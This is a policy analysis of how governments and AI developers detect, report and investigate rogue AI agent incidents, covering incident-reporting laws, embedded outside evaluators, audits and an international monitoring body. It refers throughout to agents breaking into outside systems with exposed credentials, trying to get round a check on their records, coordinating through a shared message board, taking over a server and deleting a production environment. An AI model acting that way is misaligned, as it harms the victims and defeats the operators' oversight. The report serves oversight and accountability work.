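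Much of the preparation for a rogue agent is the same as for an ordinary cyberattack. FedScoop's opinion article *Can government and industry prove they’re ready for a cyberattack?* describes an exercise in which an analyst detects an intruder but does not know who can approve disabling the account. That gap would delay the response to either a stolen password or a rogue agent in a hospital. A short joint exercise can reveal it. SecurityWeek's *CISA Conducts First AI Cyber Incident Response Exercise* describes a four-hour rehearsal that simulated an attack on an AI-enabled system and had CISA and companies practise sharing information. The same participants could spend another hour on what they would do if the operator could not stop the agent.

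Extreme cases also leave no time to learn from mistakes. A government that discovers during a crisis that it cannot reach the cloud companies may not get another attempt, unlike a company that mishandles a deleted database.

The case is weaker for measures with no everyday use. Work on global network shutdowns or on AI systems that hunt other AI systems would not help a company with a misconfigured sandbox, and there is little evidence that such measures would succeed. A government with few specialists should put most of their time into contact lists, authority to act, credential revocation, preserved logs and rehearsed shutdowns. It should leave the last-resort options to a small research team that does not also have to respond to alerts.

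## What developers must tell governments, and what they tell by choice

A government can use its emergency contacts and powers only if somebody tells it that an incident is under way. In 2026 that somebody was usually a company, which largely decided what to say, to whom and when.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by frontier developers, described the main channels in slides for NIST's May workshop, *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). Information sharing is a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to a designated authority, due by a deadline, that a qualifying incident has occurred. Information typically flows only from the company to the authority. Public disclosure also reaches competitors and any victims nobody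 has yet identified.

The Forum runs a channel for sharing information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities. Rogue behaviour by a developer's own agent is hard to place in these categories, because the Forum defines "threats" as attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it. The slides also warn against sharing schemes that trigger reporting duties by accident. This worry is reasonable, because a company's lawyers might well advise it to keep quiet about a faulty sandbox if telling a competitor set off a legal reporting deadline.

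### The binding rules

California has the only US state law of this kind already in force. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report four kinds of "critical safety incident":

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
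- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as a risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk

Only the deception category can cover an event that has not yet harmed anyone, and it exempts tests designed to elicit deception. The Hugging Face break-in might have qualified, because OpenAI's agents had tried to get round a check on their records during a test designed to measure hacking, not deception. But the check did not exist, and OpenAI would have made the first judgement about whether catastrophic risk had materially increased.

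New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, or RAISE Act, gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53. The governor signed its final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) shows that the act shares key definitions with SB 53, including the deception category. A developer must report whenever it reasonably believes an incident has occurred, even if it is not certain, according to the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law*.

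The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk" to report serious incidents without undue delay. The code of practice, which developers can sign to help show that they comply, adds deadlines. Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for other serious harm.

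US cyber law instead puts the duty to report mostly on the victim. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) will require companies in critical sectors to report substantial incidents to CISA. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that the final rule went to the White House on 1 October and was still under review on 11 November. Narrower duties already apply. Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* notes that cleared defence contractors have 72 hours to tell the Pentagon about a cyber incident, and listed companies have four days to file a disclosure with the Securities and Exchange Commission.

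| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code | CIRCIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status in late 2026 | In force | Takes effect 1 January 2027 | In force; signing the code is voluntary | Final rule under White House review on 11 November |
| Trigger | Critical safety incident | Critical safety incident, or reasonable belief that one occurred | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, breach of fundamental rights law, or serious disruption of critical infrastructure; the code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Substantial cyber incident at a covered organisation, or a ransom payment |
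| Deadline | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | 72 hours; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment |
| Recipient | California Office of Emergency Services; police or another suitable authority for imminent danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; a suitable authority for imminent danger | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | CISA |
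| Near-misses | Only if they meet the deception test | Only if they meet the deception test | No | No |
| Tests of unreleased models | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Yes, if the event meets the definition | Open to argument | Only if an agent breaks into a covered organisation, which must then report |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Subpoena, then court action |

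The New York penalties come from BillTrack50's summary of the bill, and the CIRCIA powers from Infosecurity Magazine's *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (2026). The EU entry on unreleased models is uncertain because the AI Act's definition leaves out models in research or prototyping before release, while signatories to the code are expected to manage risks throughout a model's life.

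California's SB 53 fines only developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so. For the largest companies, a $1 million fine is small compared with the commercial cost of admitting to a serious incident. The EU's fines are a much stronger threat because they are set as a percentage of turnover.

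A more basic weakness is that the reporting deadlines start when the developer discovers or suspects an incident, so a company that does not look for incidents will have none to report. A 72-hour deadline would have made no difference in the months before Anthropic found Claude Opus 4.6's January break-in. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify incidents and fining them if they don't follow their own procedures. They must also send the Office of Emergency Services a summary, every three months by default, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. Neither duty sets a minimum standard for how developers search for incidents, so a developer could comply with a fairly weak procedure.

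### Practices 8 to 10

The last three practices in the US agencies' October document cover what operators should tell victims, the government and the public. National Law Review gives the fullest account of them.

Under Practice 8, operators should notify anyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including third parties that were not its final target. For example, when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face with exposed credentials, the users who owned those credentials were affected too. Operators should also give timelines and transcripts to victims' incident responders, and share lessons with the other companies involved, such as model developers and evaluation providers.

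Under practice 9, operators first make any reports the law requires, then voluntarily send CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center information about control incidents and near-misses. The agencies want these reports to focus on the agent's unsanctioned actions and why it took them, not only on which systems it compromised. A cyber report on the July break-in might list the servers and code repositories that the agents reached. CAISSI would also need to know about the impossible tasks and the shared message board, because another developer could check for both.

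Practice 10 covers public disclosure, which The Vanguard USA says should happen "as early as feasible" where appropriate. Early disclosure can warn victims the operator has not identified, though it may reveal a flaw before anyone has fixed it.

A developer can ignore all three practices without breaking the law. It may still face consequences later, because National Law Review expects the document to become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably. But that pressure comes mainly from lawsuits, and victims cannot sue over incidents they never learn about.

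### What Congress has proposed

Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand introduced S. 5601, the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, on 29 September. The Vanguard USA's *Senate bill S. 5601 targets Pentagon AI supplier security* (2026) reports that the bill would cover companies that hold or seek Pentagon AI contracts worth at least $100 million in total. They must also have spent at least $1 billion on AI research and development over three years, or use a model from a company that did. The bill went to the Senate Armed Services Committee. If it became law, the Pentagon would then have 180 days to write the regulations.

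Suppliers would have 72 hours to report any acute national security risk, such as the theft of model weights. Rogue behaviour would more often fall under a slower rule, described in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026). Suppliers would have seven days to report a model's worrying conduct after finding it material. The information they must provide includes past evasions of safeguards and "unprompted autonomous actions", and they would have to recertify its accuracy at least every 90 days.

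The seven-day rule suits rogue behaviour better than SB 53 does, because it applies even if no one has been hurt. However, a developer without a large Pentagon contract would not have to report to the Pentagon. This gap may matter, since the Pentagon left Anthropic out of its May agreements with AI companies after a dispute over military use of Claude.

Other bills would have companies report elsewhere. Representative Nathaniel Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act would give companies seven days to tell the Commerce Department about incidents such as a model's attempt to evade human oversight, according to PYMNTS. In the most serious cases, the department would have 48 hours to inform Congress. A bipartisan "kill switch" bill announced by Rep. Ted Lieu's office would require companies to report certain incidents to the Department of Homeland Security and preserve forensic records. The FRONTIER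 Act would set a 72-hour reporting deadline and create a public registry of large frontier developers, according to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*.

If several of these bills passed, one incident could require notices to five or six offices, each with its own definition and deadline. SB 53 offers a way to reduce the duplication by letting California's emergency office designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document with equivalent or stricter reporting standards. A developer that follows the designated federal standard then counts as complying with the state's reporting requirements. Congress could adopt a common report form without first agreeing on which department should receive it.

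### The Medicare case under each rule

An OpenAI agent acted without authorisation on Australia's Medicare portal on 18 June, and OpenAI told the Australian government 84 days later. The table applies each rule as if it had been in force, and assumes that OpenAI understood the incident on the day it happened.

| Rule | Would OpenAI have had to report? | To whom | Latest date |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Probably not, unless someone was hurt or the agent deceived OpenAI in a way that met the test | California Office of Emergency Services | 3 July |
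| RAISE Act | Probably not, for the same reasons | New York Department of Financial Services | 21 June |
| EU code of practice | Possibly, as a serious cybersecurity breach | EU AI Office | 23 June |
| CIRCIA | No, because an Australian government portal is not covered US infrastructure | None | None |
| S. 5601 | Probably, if OpenAI judged the conduct material | Pentagon | 25 June |
| Practice 8 | No, but it asks operators to notify the victim | Australian government | No legal deadline |

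SB 53 was the only one of the US rules in force in June, and it probably did not require the developer to report anything. It is also unclear whether EU rules required a report, because the incident happened in Australia and may have involved a model that was not on sale in Europe.

The dates would also be later if OpenAI discovered the incident later. If it had discovered the incident on 9 September, telling Australia on the 10th would have been prompt by any of these standards. An investigator would therefore need the date of discovery, and reporting rules should require it. SB 53's report form covers the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use of a model, but not when the developer discovered it.

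The notice would have gone to Australia only under the voluntary practice. A report to California might never have got there, because SB 53 lists the bodies to which officials may pass reports: the state legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. The federal government could then have alerted the Australian government, but SB 53 does not require anyone to tell the victim.

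### Whether to make near-miss reporting compulsory

The argument for compulsory reporting is that serious harm from rogue agents is still rare, so a register of harmful events would contain too few cases to learn from. If one control incident in 100 causes serious harm, a register limited to serious harm would probably have recorded one or none of the about 80 cases that the Mitiga executive counted. The other cases still show which tasks, settings and models lead agents to break limits. An early report of the message board at OpenAI could have led other developers to check their own servers, and might have prompted somebody to ask OpenAI what it had done about the board.

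Such reports are useful only if readers can compare them. Eurasia Review proposes a common record of the agent's task, the boundary it crossed, the available evidence, how the operator contained the agent, and the effects that followed. Another developer would learn much more from these five items than from SB 53's short form, and the company would not have to publish a working exploit.

Companies' strongest objection is likely to be legal exposure. A file of near-misses could become evidence that a developer knew its agents were dangerous. National Law Review expects the new definitions to appear in litigation discovery, contracts and insurance questionnaires, and notes that the October document does not address legal privilege. SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public-records law, but a court could still order a company to produce its own copy. Private parties cannot sue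 under New York's law, as IRMI notes, but a victim might still find other grounds.

Without some protection, a company might investigate less or write less down. A reasonable rule would bar regulators from using a near-miss report as grounds for a penalty if it was filed promptly, but let them punish concealment. Victims should still have access to the underlying facts, or companies could escape responsibility for a dangerous practice by reporting it.

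Over-reporting is a practical difficulty. Companies commenting on CIRCIA warned that a broad definition would flood CISA with low-impact reports, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity On Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). By one estimate, CIRCIA could cover about 316,000 organisations. There are only a handful of frontier developers, but each runs many tests. If 1% of the runs in Anthropic's July search had counted as near-misses, the company would have had to file more than 1,400 reports.

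A rule could avoid most of this by requiring one report per cause, with a count of affected runs. It could also limit the duty to clear events, such as an agent reaching an outside system without permission, using a credential its operator did not issue, or altering its own logs. An agent that only considered breaking a rule would not trigger a report. Less serious cases could go into a quarterly summary.

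The Frontier Model Forum's slides also warn against deadlines that are too short for thorough analysis. OpenAI took nine days to recognise the June takeover of its server for what it was, so a report within 72 hours of the act would have missed the most important fact. SB 53 and the RAISE Act both let developers amend a report later, so a short deadline seems acceptable for a first notice but not for an explanation of the cause.

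Leaks are a serious risk because the reports would describe weaknesses in valuable systems, including some the company might not yet have fixed. In May 2026, for example, CISA learnt that keys to some of its own internal cloud systems were in a public code repository, according to Help Net Security's *CISA folds its own hard-won lessons into coordinated vulnerability disclosure guidance* (2026). The researcher who found them had sent nine notification emails without an answer, and CISA finally heard about the keys from a reporter. It then had to write a response plan during the incident because it had none for GitHub or cloud systems.

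The episode supports the slides' warning that a reporting mandate cannot replace the ability to respond. A compulsory scheme would need a staffed inbox and secure storage before the first report arrived, and should collect exploit details only when officials have a use for them. Under those conditions, requiring frontier developers to report near misses looks worthwhile. Extending the requirement to every business that uses an agent would bring far more reports, mostly from companies that see only part of the agent's record.

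### Victims who never find out

Victims can't report attacks they haven't noticed, and at least two of the victims in Anthropic's case had noticed nothing. Others may mistake the agent for a human criminal and report an ordinary hack to CISA. The form that CISA introduced on 9 November asks about malware, social engineering, hacking techniques and insider threats in standard terms, which should help staff spot related cases. But staff can't learn who the operator is from the form if the victim doesn't know.

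Late notice can also make an investigation impossible. If logs are kept for the usual 90 days, a victim told after 84 days, as the Australian government was, would have six days to save the earliest records. In the Gemini case, the earliest records would have been gone for about a month by the time Google confirmed it. CIRCIA's proposed rule would require covered organisations to keep records of a reported incident for two years, but this does not help an organisation that does not know it has an incident to report.

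Contracts can close part of the gap. ExecutiveGov reports that participants in NIST's workshop wanted stronger contract terms on incident notification, and the Mitiga executive in TechRadar advises companies to include such terms in every agreement with an agent vendor. A hospital that buys an agent can do this, but the Australian government only ran a portal that someone else's agent visited, so it had no agreement with OpenAI to add such terms to.

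Strangers therefore need a legal right to be notified, which none of the AI-specific rules in force gives them. They also need to be reachable. CISA and four allied agencies advise software suppliers to publish a contact file called security.txt, handle security reports separately from customer support, and acknowledge a researcher's report within two or three business days. Any organisation with a public website could do the same, and an operator that got no answer could ask the national cyber agency to make contact.

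A legal duty could require notice in two stages. Within a day or so of tracing an agent's activity to an outside system, the operator would send the dates, network addresses and accounts involved, with a request to preserve logs. The operator would not first have to establish whether anyone had instructed the agent. The transcripts and an explanation could follow once investigators had checked them.

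## How the work could be divided between agencies and developers

A duty to notify victims would still depend on the operator noticing what its agent had done. In the best-documented cases of 2026, the operator was the developer, so the company under suspicion also held most of the evidence. Governments could leave this arrangement in place or give parts of the work to evaluators, auditors, agencies or an international body. The work consists of six tasks.

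| Task | Who holds the data | Who has the skill | Who has authority today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The developer | Developers, specialist evaluators, UK AISI and CAISSI | The EU AI Office can demand access; UK AISI and CAISSI test by agreement |
| Watching internal runs | The developer | Developers and a few outside evaluators | The developer, which largely decides who else may look |
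| Watching customers' use | The company hosting the model, and the customer | Developers and large cloud companies | Each company on its own systems, within contracts and privacy law |
| Detection on the internet | Victims, cloud companies and network operators | National cyber agencies and security firms | The owner of each system; agencies with legal authority |
| Investigation | The operator has the trajectory, the victim its own logs | Developers, security firms and a few research groups | Police, courts and some regulators; researchers need an invitation |
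| Ordering a stop | The operator | The operator's engineers | The operator; courts; the EU AI Office for models on the market |

Police may have less authority than the table suggests. In the Hindustan Times article *Should AI labs be treated like the owners of dangerous animals?*, Rune Kvist, who runs a company that insures AI firms, points out that American hacking law depends on intent. If no human meant to hack anyone, there may be no crime to investigate. Gabe Weil of the Institute for Law and AI instead proposes strict liability, under which whoever carries out a risky activity is liable for any harm it causes, as the keeper of a wild animal is. Victims could then sue, and a court could order the company to produce its records, but only after someone had suffered harm and traced it to the company.

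Existing tests are weakest at covering how customers use agents. Bollinger and colleagues describe a case from December 2025 in which Amazon's cloud business gave a coding agent a routine bug to fix. The agent decided that the most efficient solution was to delete and rebuild the production environment, which caused a 13-hour outage. They also found that people supervise agents less carefully as the agents prove useful, and gradually hand over decisions they never intended to delegate. Only the customer can see when its staff have stopped checking the agent's work, although the model provider can see the agent's requests.

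### Developers monitoring themselves

Developers could do most of these tasks sooner than anyone else because they hold the complete records, know which runs are live and can end a run without asking permission. Anthropic could search 481 million transcripts because it already had both the transcripts and a model to read them. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, proposed that developers administer their own safety tests and withhold any model they could not verify as safe.

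Hindustan Times objects that the break-ins happened during that kind of test. Withholding a model from the public does not protect outsiders whom the model attacks during testing. In *The Conversation We Need to Have About Regulating AI*, Toh (2026) similarly argues that safeguards must cover risky non-public uses of models.

Whether a government can trust a company to report on itself depends on the part of the work involved. Companies have been fairly candid about incidents they knew they had. Hindustan Times accuses them of keeping quiet until a victim or a rival spoke up. That criticism is fair for the June takeover of OpenAI's package server, but not for the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed within a day of making the connection.

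The companies' record of looking for incidents is worse. Anthropic began its search only after OpenAI's disclosure. By October, four companies together had disclosed roughly 30 incidents. In November, California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general called the Hugging Face incident one of 80 that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The gap could mean that OpenAI left many incidents unpublished, or that the state counts smaller events. The attorney general's claims are allegations in a lawsuit, and the state has an interest in a high number.

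A company has good reason to disclose an incident that a victim is about to discover, but much less reason to search for incidents that nobody else would find. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check how it searches.

### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed that every frontier developer give a team of outside evaluators ongoing, "employee-like access" (quoted in Gyges 2026, *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*). The evaluators would verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess its training processes and finished models. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged the same day that his company would match the proposal.

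Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the best case for embedding outside evaluators in AI companies. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested the final version of a model, shortly before its release. A misaligned model could do damage inside the company long before then, for instance by tampering with its successor. Much also depends on things that testing the model can't reveal, such as whether the company's monitors cover every deployment and what staff do when an alert arrives. An OpenAI team noticed some of the agents' forbidden internet access in May, but the agents carried on. An outsider who had seen the same records and was responsible for asking about them might have got a different result.

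The access companies have granted varies widely. The table compares the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack with three later arrangements.

| | METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, summer 2026 | METR at Anthropic, from October | Apollo Research at OpenAI, announced in November | Transluce at OpenAI, from December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Three people, six days on site | Six people, ongoing | Six people, four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, six weeks |
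| Access | Records that OpenAI supplied on request | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk teams, minus customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture | Selected models, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | A handful of models, selected evaluations and many transcripts |
| Talking to staff | Interviews with nine researchers | As freely as a colleague could, outside the excluded categories | Approved staff; OpenAI joins the loop before substantive talks with others | Approved researchers |
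| Publication | OpenAI could remove non-public information | No veto; Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories | OpenAI can request redactions; remarks by staff need its attestation or independent proof | OpenAI can request redactions; nothing about internal-only models |

METR's terms at Anthropic are the most generous of the four. Anthropic announced them on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, without revealing the redacted text, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks by people who may also work with its competitors, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share such details when the stakes justify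 it. For the same reason, METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work.

Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, needs Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier receive more information and can publish without approval. Only METR is in the top tier. METR cannot see customer data, which may be unavoidable for privacy reasons, so even the outside team with the most access cannot check how Claude behaves at a hospital or a bank.

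OpenAI took longer and offered less. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, it published principles for outside assessors in September that included time to fix a problem before publication. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. METR's first assessment covers misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. METR sets its own priorities within that run. Goodfire studies what happens inside models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work.

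None of this amounts to what Altman promised. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that its access is not comparable to "employee-like" access. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, as saying that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. This restriction matters because OpenAI partly attributes its slow response to no single team being able to recognise the behaviour, and an outsider who could read messages between teams might have recognised it. OpenAI replies that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects the relationships to deepen.

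The ban on Transluce publishing results about internal-only models is a more serious limit than the missing Slack messages. An unreleased research model drove most of the Hugging Face attack. Under these terms, Transluce could have studied that model and reported to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but could not have told the public or a government what it found.

Gyges rejects the whole approach, arguing that METR's staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority it has granted. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks, though Clubic notes that the company itself calls the parallel imperfect. One large difference is that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners. METR is more independent financially. Its *How we recommend assessing risks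 of loss of control* discloses that it takes no payment for its risk assessments, though companies supply access and computing credit.

By the end of November 2026, METR was working inside Anthropic, and OpenAI had signed its agreements, but Transluce's staff had not yet started. Transluce's pilot would run into January and Apollo Research's into the spring, so the first real evidence about embedding at OpenAI should arrive in 2027. Transluce and OpenAI have agreed that a fuller assessment should follow early that year.

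### What outsiders can learn without weights and logs

Outsiders can learn a lot about misuse just by sending prompts. In May, The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) described UK AISI staff sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot until it gave a recipe for anthrax. They needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT model. By then the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it had tested, without being told how the companies trained any of them.

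Rogue behaviour is harder to find this way because the tester wants to know what an agent will do unasked, perhaps on the third day of an impossible task, and cannot request it. Apollo Research argues that testing final versions could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. UK AISI's July tests caught rogue behaviour in models it had not trained, but the institute was operating the models itself and had its own complete logs.

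Logs seem to matter more than weights in an investigation. Wijk and colleagues reconstructed the Hugging Face attack from the agents' records, without access to the research model that drove most of it. White-box access, including access to weights, is more useful before an incident, when a tester is looking for evaluation awareness.

Outside reviewers cannot learn everything from records alone. For a 2025 review of one of Anthropic's risk reports, METR used existing internal documents, written answers to its questions and interviews with key employees. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) used raw reasoning from the participating developers' most capable internal models, together with private information about how they used and monitored AI. The companies approved which non-public facts could appear in the report, so METR may have understood more than its readers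 could.

Access also does little good if investigators cannot understand the material they receive. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) quotes Ryan Greenblatt, one of the three Hugging Face investigators, who found that the AI assistants' output was often "wrong, overconfident, or really hard to understand". He also said that the field lacks good ways to understand what many agents are doing together. It is fairer to conclude from this that six days was too short and that better tools would help any investigator, including a government one, than to discount the investigation, as the magazine does. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

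### Audits that a law or a pledge requires

Mandatory audits would deal with the objection that a company can withdraw its invitation, because a developer could not cancel an audit after a bad result. Illinois's Senate Bill 315 relies on independent audits of frontier developers. California's Assembly Bill 1405, introduced in 2025, centres on a state register of AI auditors and includes a way to report their misconduct. An auditor who could lose a registration would have a reason to be strict.

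The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September, includes similar commitments but creates no legal duty. The companies promised internal controls, a board committee and an external auditor, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Anthropic says it pledged to work with external "auditors or evaluators", wording that would let a signatory use an evaluator instead of an auditor.

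Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since cited the accord when announcing evaluators. Mowshowitz finds it plausible that OpenAI's pilots satisfy the accord but insists they fall short of Altman's earlier pledge, which would mean the accord requires less of OpenAI than Altman promised.

The main weakness of this arrangement is that auditors have no agreed standard to audit against. Accountants check a company's books against rules that their profession has developed over decades, but nobody has settled how much of its agents' activity a developer should monitor or how many missed incidents are too many. Transluce will use the AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard, but only to document the conditions under which Transluce worked. Without agreed measures of safety, auditors would mostly check whether a developer had followed its own procedures, which might be poor.

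Independence rules would also shrink a small pool of experts. CNA reports that experts are concerned about Anthropic and OpenAI choosing their own reviewers, but a strict law might exclude many of the people who understand these systems best. Gyges suggests, for example, that METR would probably have to recuse itself from work on Anthropic under the rules that bind accountants. Regulators could reduce the problem by assigning auditors themselves and requiring a gap between working for a developer and auditing it. OpenAI already lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among its protocols.

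Audits suit some of the six tasks much better than others. A yearly audit could confirm that every route has a monitor, that the developer keeps logs for long enough and that test alerts reach a person, but it could not detect rogue behaviour as it happens.

### Government testers, and the power to compel

Government testers answer to the public rather than to a developer or donor, and can use classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks. Rishi Sunak, who founded UK AISI as prime minister, told the New York Times that companies can't "mark their own homework". CAISI does similar work in the United States under agreements with developers.

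Neither institute can make a developer take part. UK AISI has no regulatory power, and The Star reports that it shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies. Some developers still cooperate. When Anthropic announced its Mythos model in April without releasing it to the public, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and its findings came out six days later. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's red team, says companies try to fix the problems it reports.

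This evidence comes from cases in which the company wanted the test. Anthropic had a strong interest in learning how dangerous Mythos was before hackers did. A developer might be less willing to let an agency inspect its training records in the week after a break-in. UK AISI's lack of training information is a concern because OpenAI's own account attributes the July behaviour partly to what its training had rewarded. A tester without that information could have documented the behaviour but not found this cause.

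The European Union has gone further. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, acting through the EU AI Office, has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. Articles 91 to 93 of the Act set out its main powers:

- It can demand documents and information from the provider.
- It can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access that may extend to source code.
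- It can tell the provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

The European Commission can fine a provider that refuses to cooperate, but UK AISI and CAISI would have to rely on persuasion. American states can also act, though mostly after an incident, as California has done with its lawsuit.

The EU's powers concern models that a company has put on the European market, but the incidents of 2026 involved models still in research. Taking a product off sale would not stop an unreleased agent already running in an American data centre. None of the three articles clearly covers an order to halt an internal run, which a government would have needed on 11 July.

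A company facing a regulator may share only what the law requires. Governments can reduce that risk by keeping voluntary cooperation open to companies and holding legal powers in reserve. A body that relies on voluntary cooperation seems sufficient for routine testing of willing companies, but it is not enough to carry out an investigation the company would prefer to avoid or to stop a run the company wants to continue. The EU's powers were four months old in December 2026, so nobody yet knows how well they work against a developer that resists.

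### Whether intelligence agencies should hold the data

Records of rogue behaviour can contain working methods for breaking into computers, so whoever stores them becomes a target. Intelligence agencies are used to being targets, while civilian groups have less protection. In 2026, METR disclosed that attackers had stolen a key for using public models and that someone had later systematically probed its public systems. It believes that nobody reached sensitive information. Agencies also have staff who can recognise a foreign intruder, which would help in the hours before anyone knows whether a break-in came from a state or a rogue AI agent.

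But the same agencies have their own uses for such material. Just Security's *AI-Cyber Operations* notes reports from June that Anthropic was helping the NSA use Mythos for offensive operations. In May, the Pentagon had reached agreements with eight companies, including OpenAI and Google, to make their AI available on classified systems. A presidential memorandum then created a programme for private companies to carry out government-supervised cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, and it does not exclude AI agents.

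The NSA is one of the two bodies to which American operators may now report control incidents. If a report described a new way to break into widely used software, part of the agency would want the flaw repaired and another part might want to exploit it. If one of the NSA's own AI agents exceeded its orders on an offensive mission, the agency would have to report on itself and would have strong reasons to classify the result, so a victim abroad would probably never hear of the incident.

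Just Security proposes tamper-proof logs for such operations, and reports to the congressional committees for defence, intelligence, justice, homeland security and foreign affairs whenever an operation exceeds its limits. Those safeguards would help with the agencies' own agents. For all other agents, a civilian body should hold the main record, including the task, the limit the agent crossed, the dates and the victims. It could pass technical details of an attack to a security agency that needs them for defence. This arrangement would be somewhat slower, but it would keep a complaint about a company's agent from going to that company's military customer.

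### Testing and regulating under one roof

UK AISI's July tests were an unexpected example of the problems with combining roles. Ciaran Martin, a former head of the National Cyber Security Centre, points out in *Control. Ownership. Perspective* that OpenAI and Anthropic made the models but UK AISI ran the operation, so the institute was responsible for what the agents did. He thinks whoever owns an agent should always answer for it. He praises the institute for accepting responsibility and changing its practice immediately, though he suspects it regrets not doing so a week earlier, when OpenAI's disclosure had already shown the danger.

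If UK AISI had also been the regulator, it would have had to investigate itself and decide its own penalty, perhaps while penalising OpenAI for similar conduct. A regulator that had tested and approved a model would also have a reason to play down later incidents. Developers may speak more freely to a tester that cannot fine them, although nobody has measured how much more they share.

A regulator that cannot test models has to rely on what developers tell it. Bank supervisors both examine and sanction, and the EU AI Office has both powers. The Office can also appoint independent experts, which partly avoids the conflict between these roles. At a minimum, a different body should probably investigate any incident the tester causes. In Britain, the National Cyber Security Centre could do the technical part of that investigation, but it helped redesign UK AISI's test environment, so it would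 not be fully independent.

### An international monitoring body

Each of these arrangements is limited to one country or one company, but agents can cross these boundaries, as the Medicare case showed. Bollinger and colleagues propose a federated monitoring body, in which national centres would share the work. It would be independent of any one country and of frontier developers. It would start with open sources, such as transcripts that users publish, and work through the national AI safety institutes to get access to data that companies and agencies keep closed.

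Such a body is attractive because it could start without waiting for a treaty. Bollinger and colleagues think philanthropic money could pay for it now, and they rate lasting funding from outside the industry as the most valuable change. The body would also combine skills that no institution currently brings together for this purpose, including network monitoring, financial records and the study of how organisations gradually come to rely on a system. Bollinger and colleagues would direct most of its early attention to agents that a bank or ministry has deployed legitimately and that slowly exceed their role, because present systems are already capable of this.

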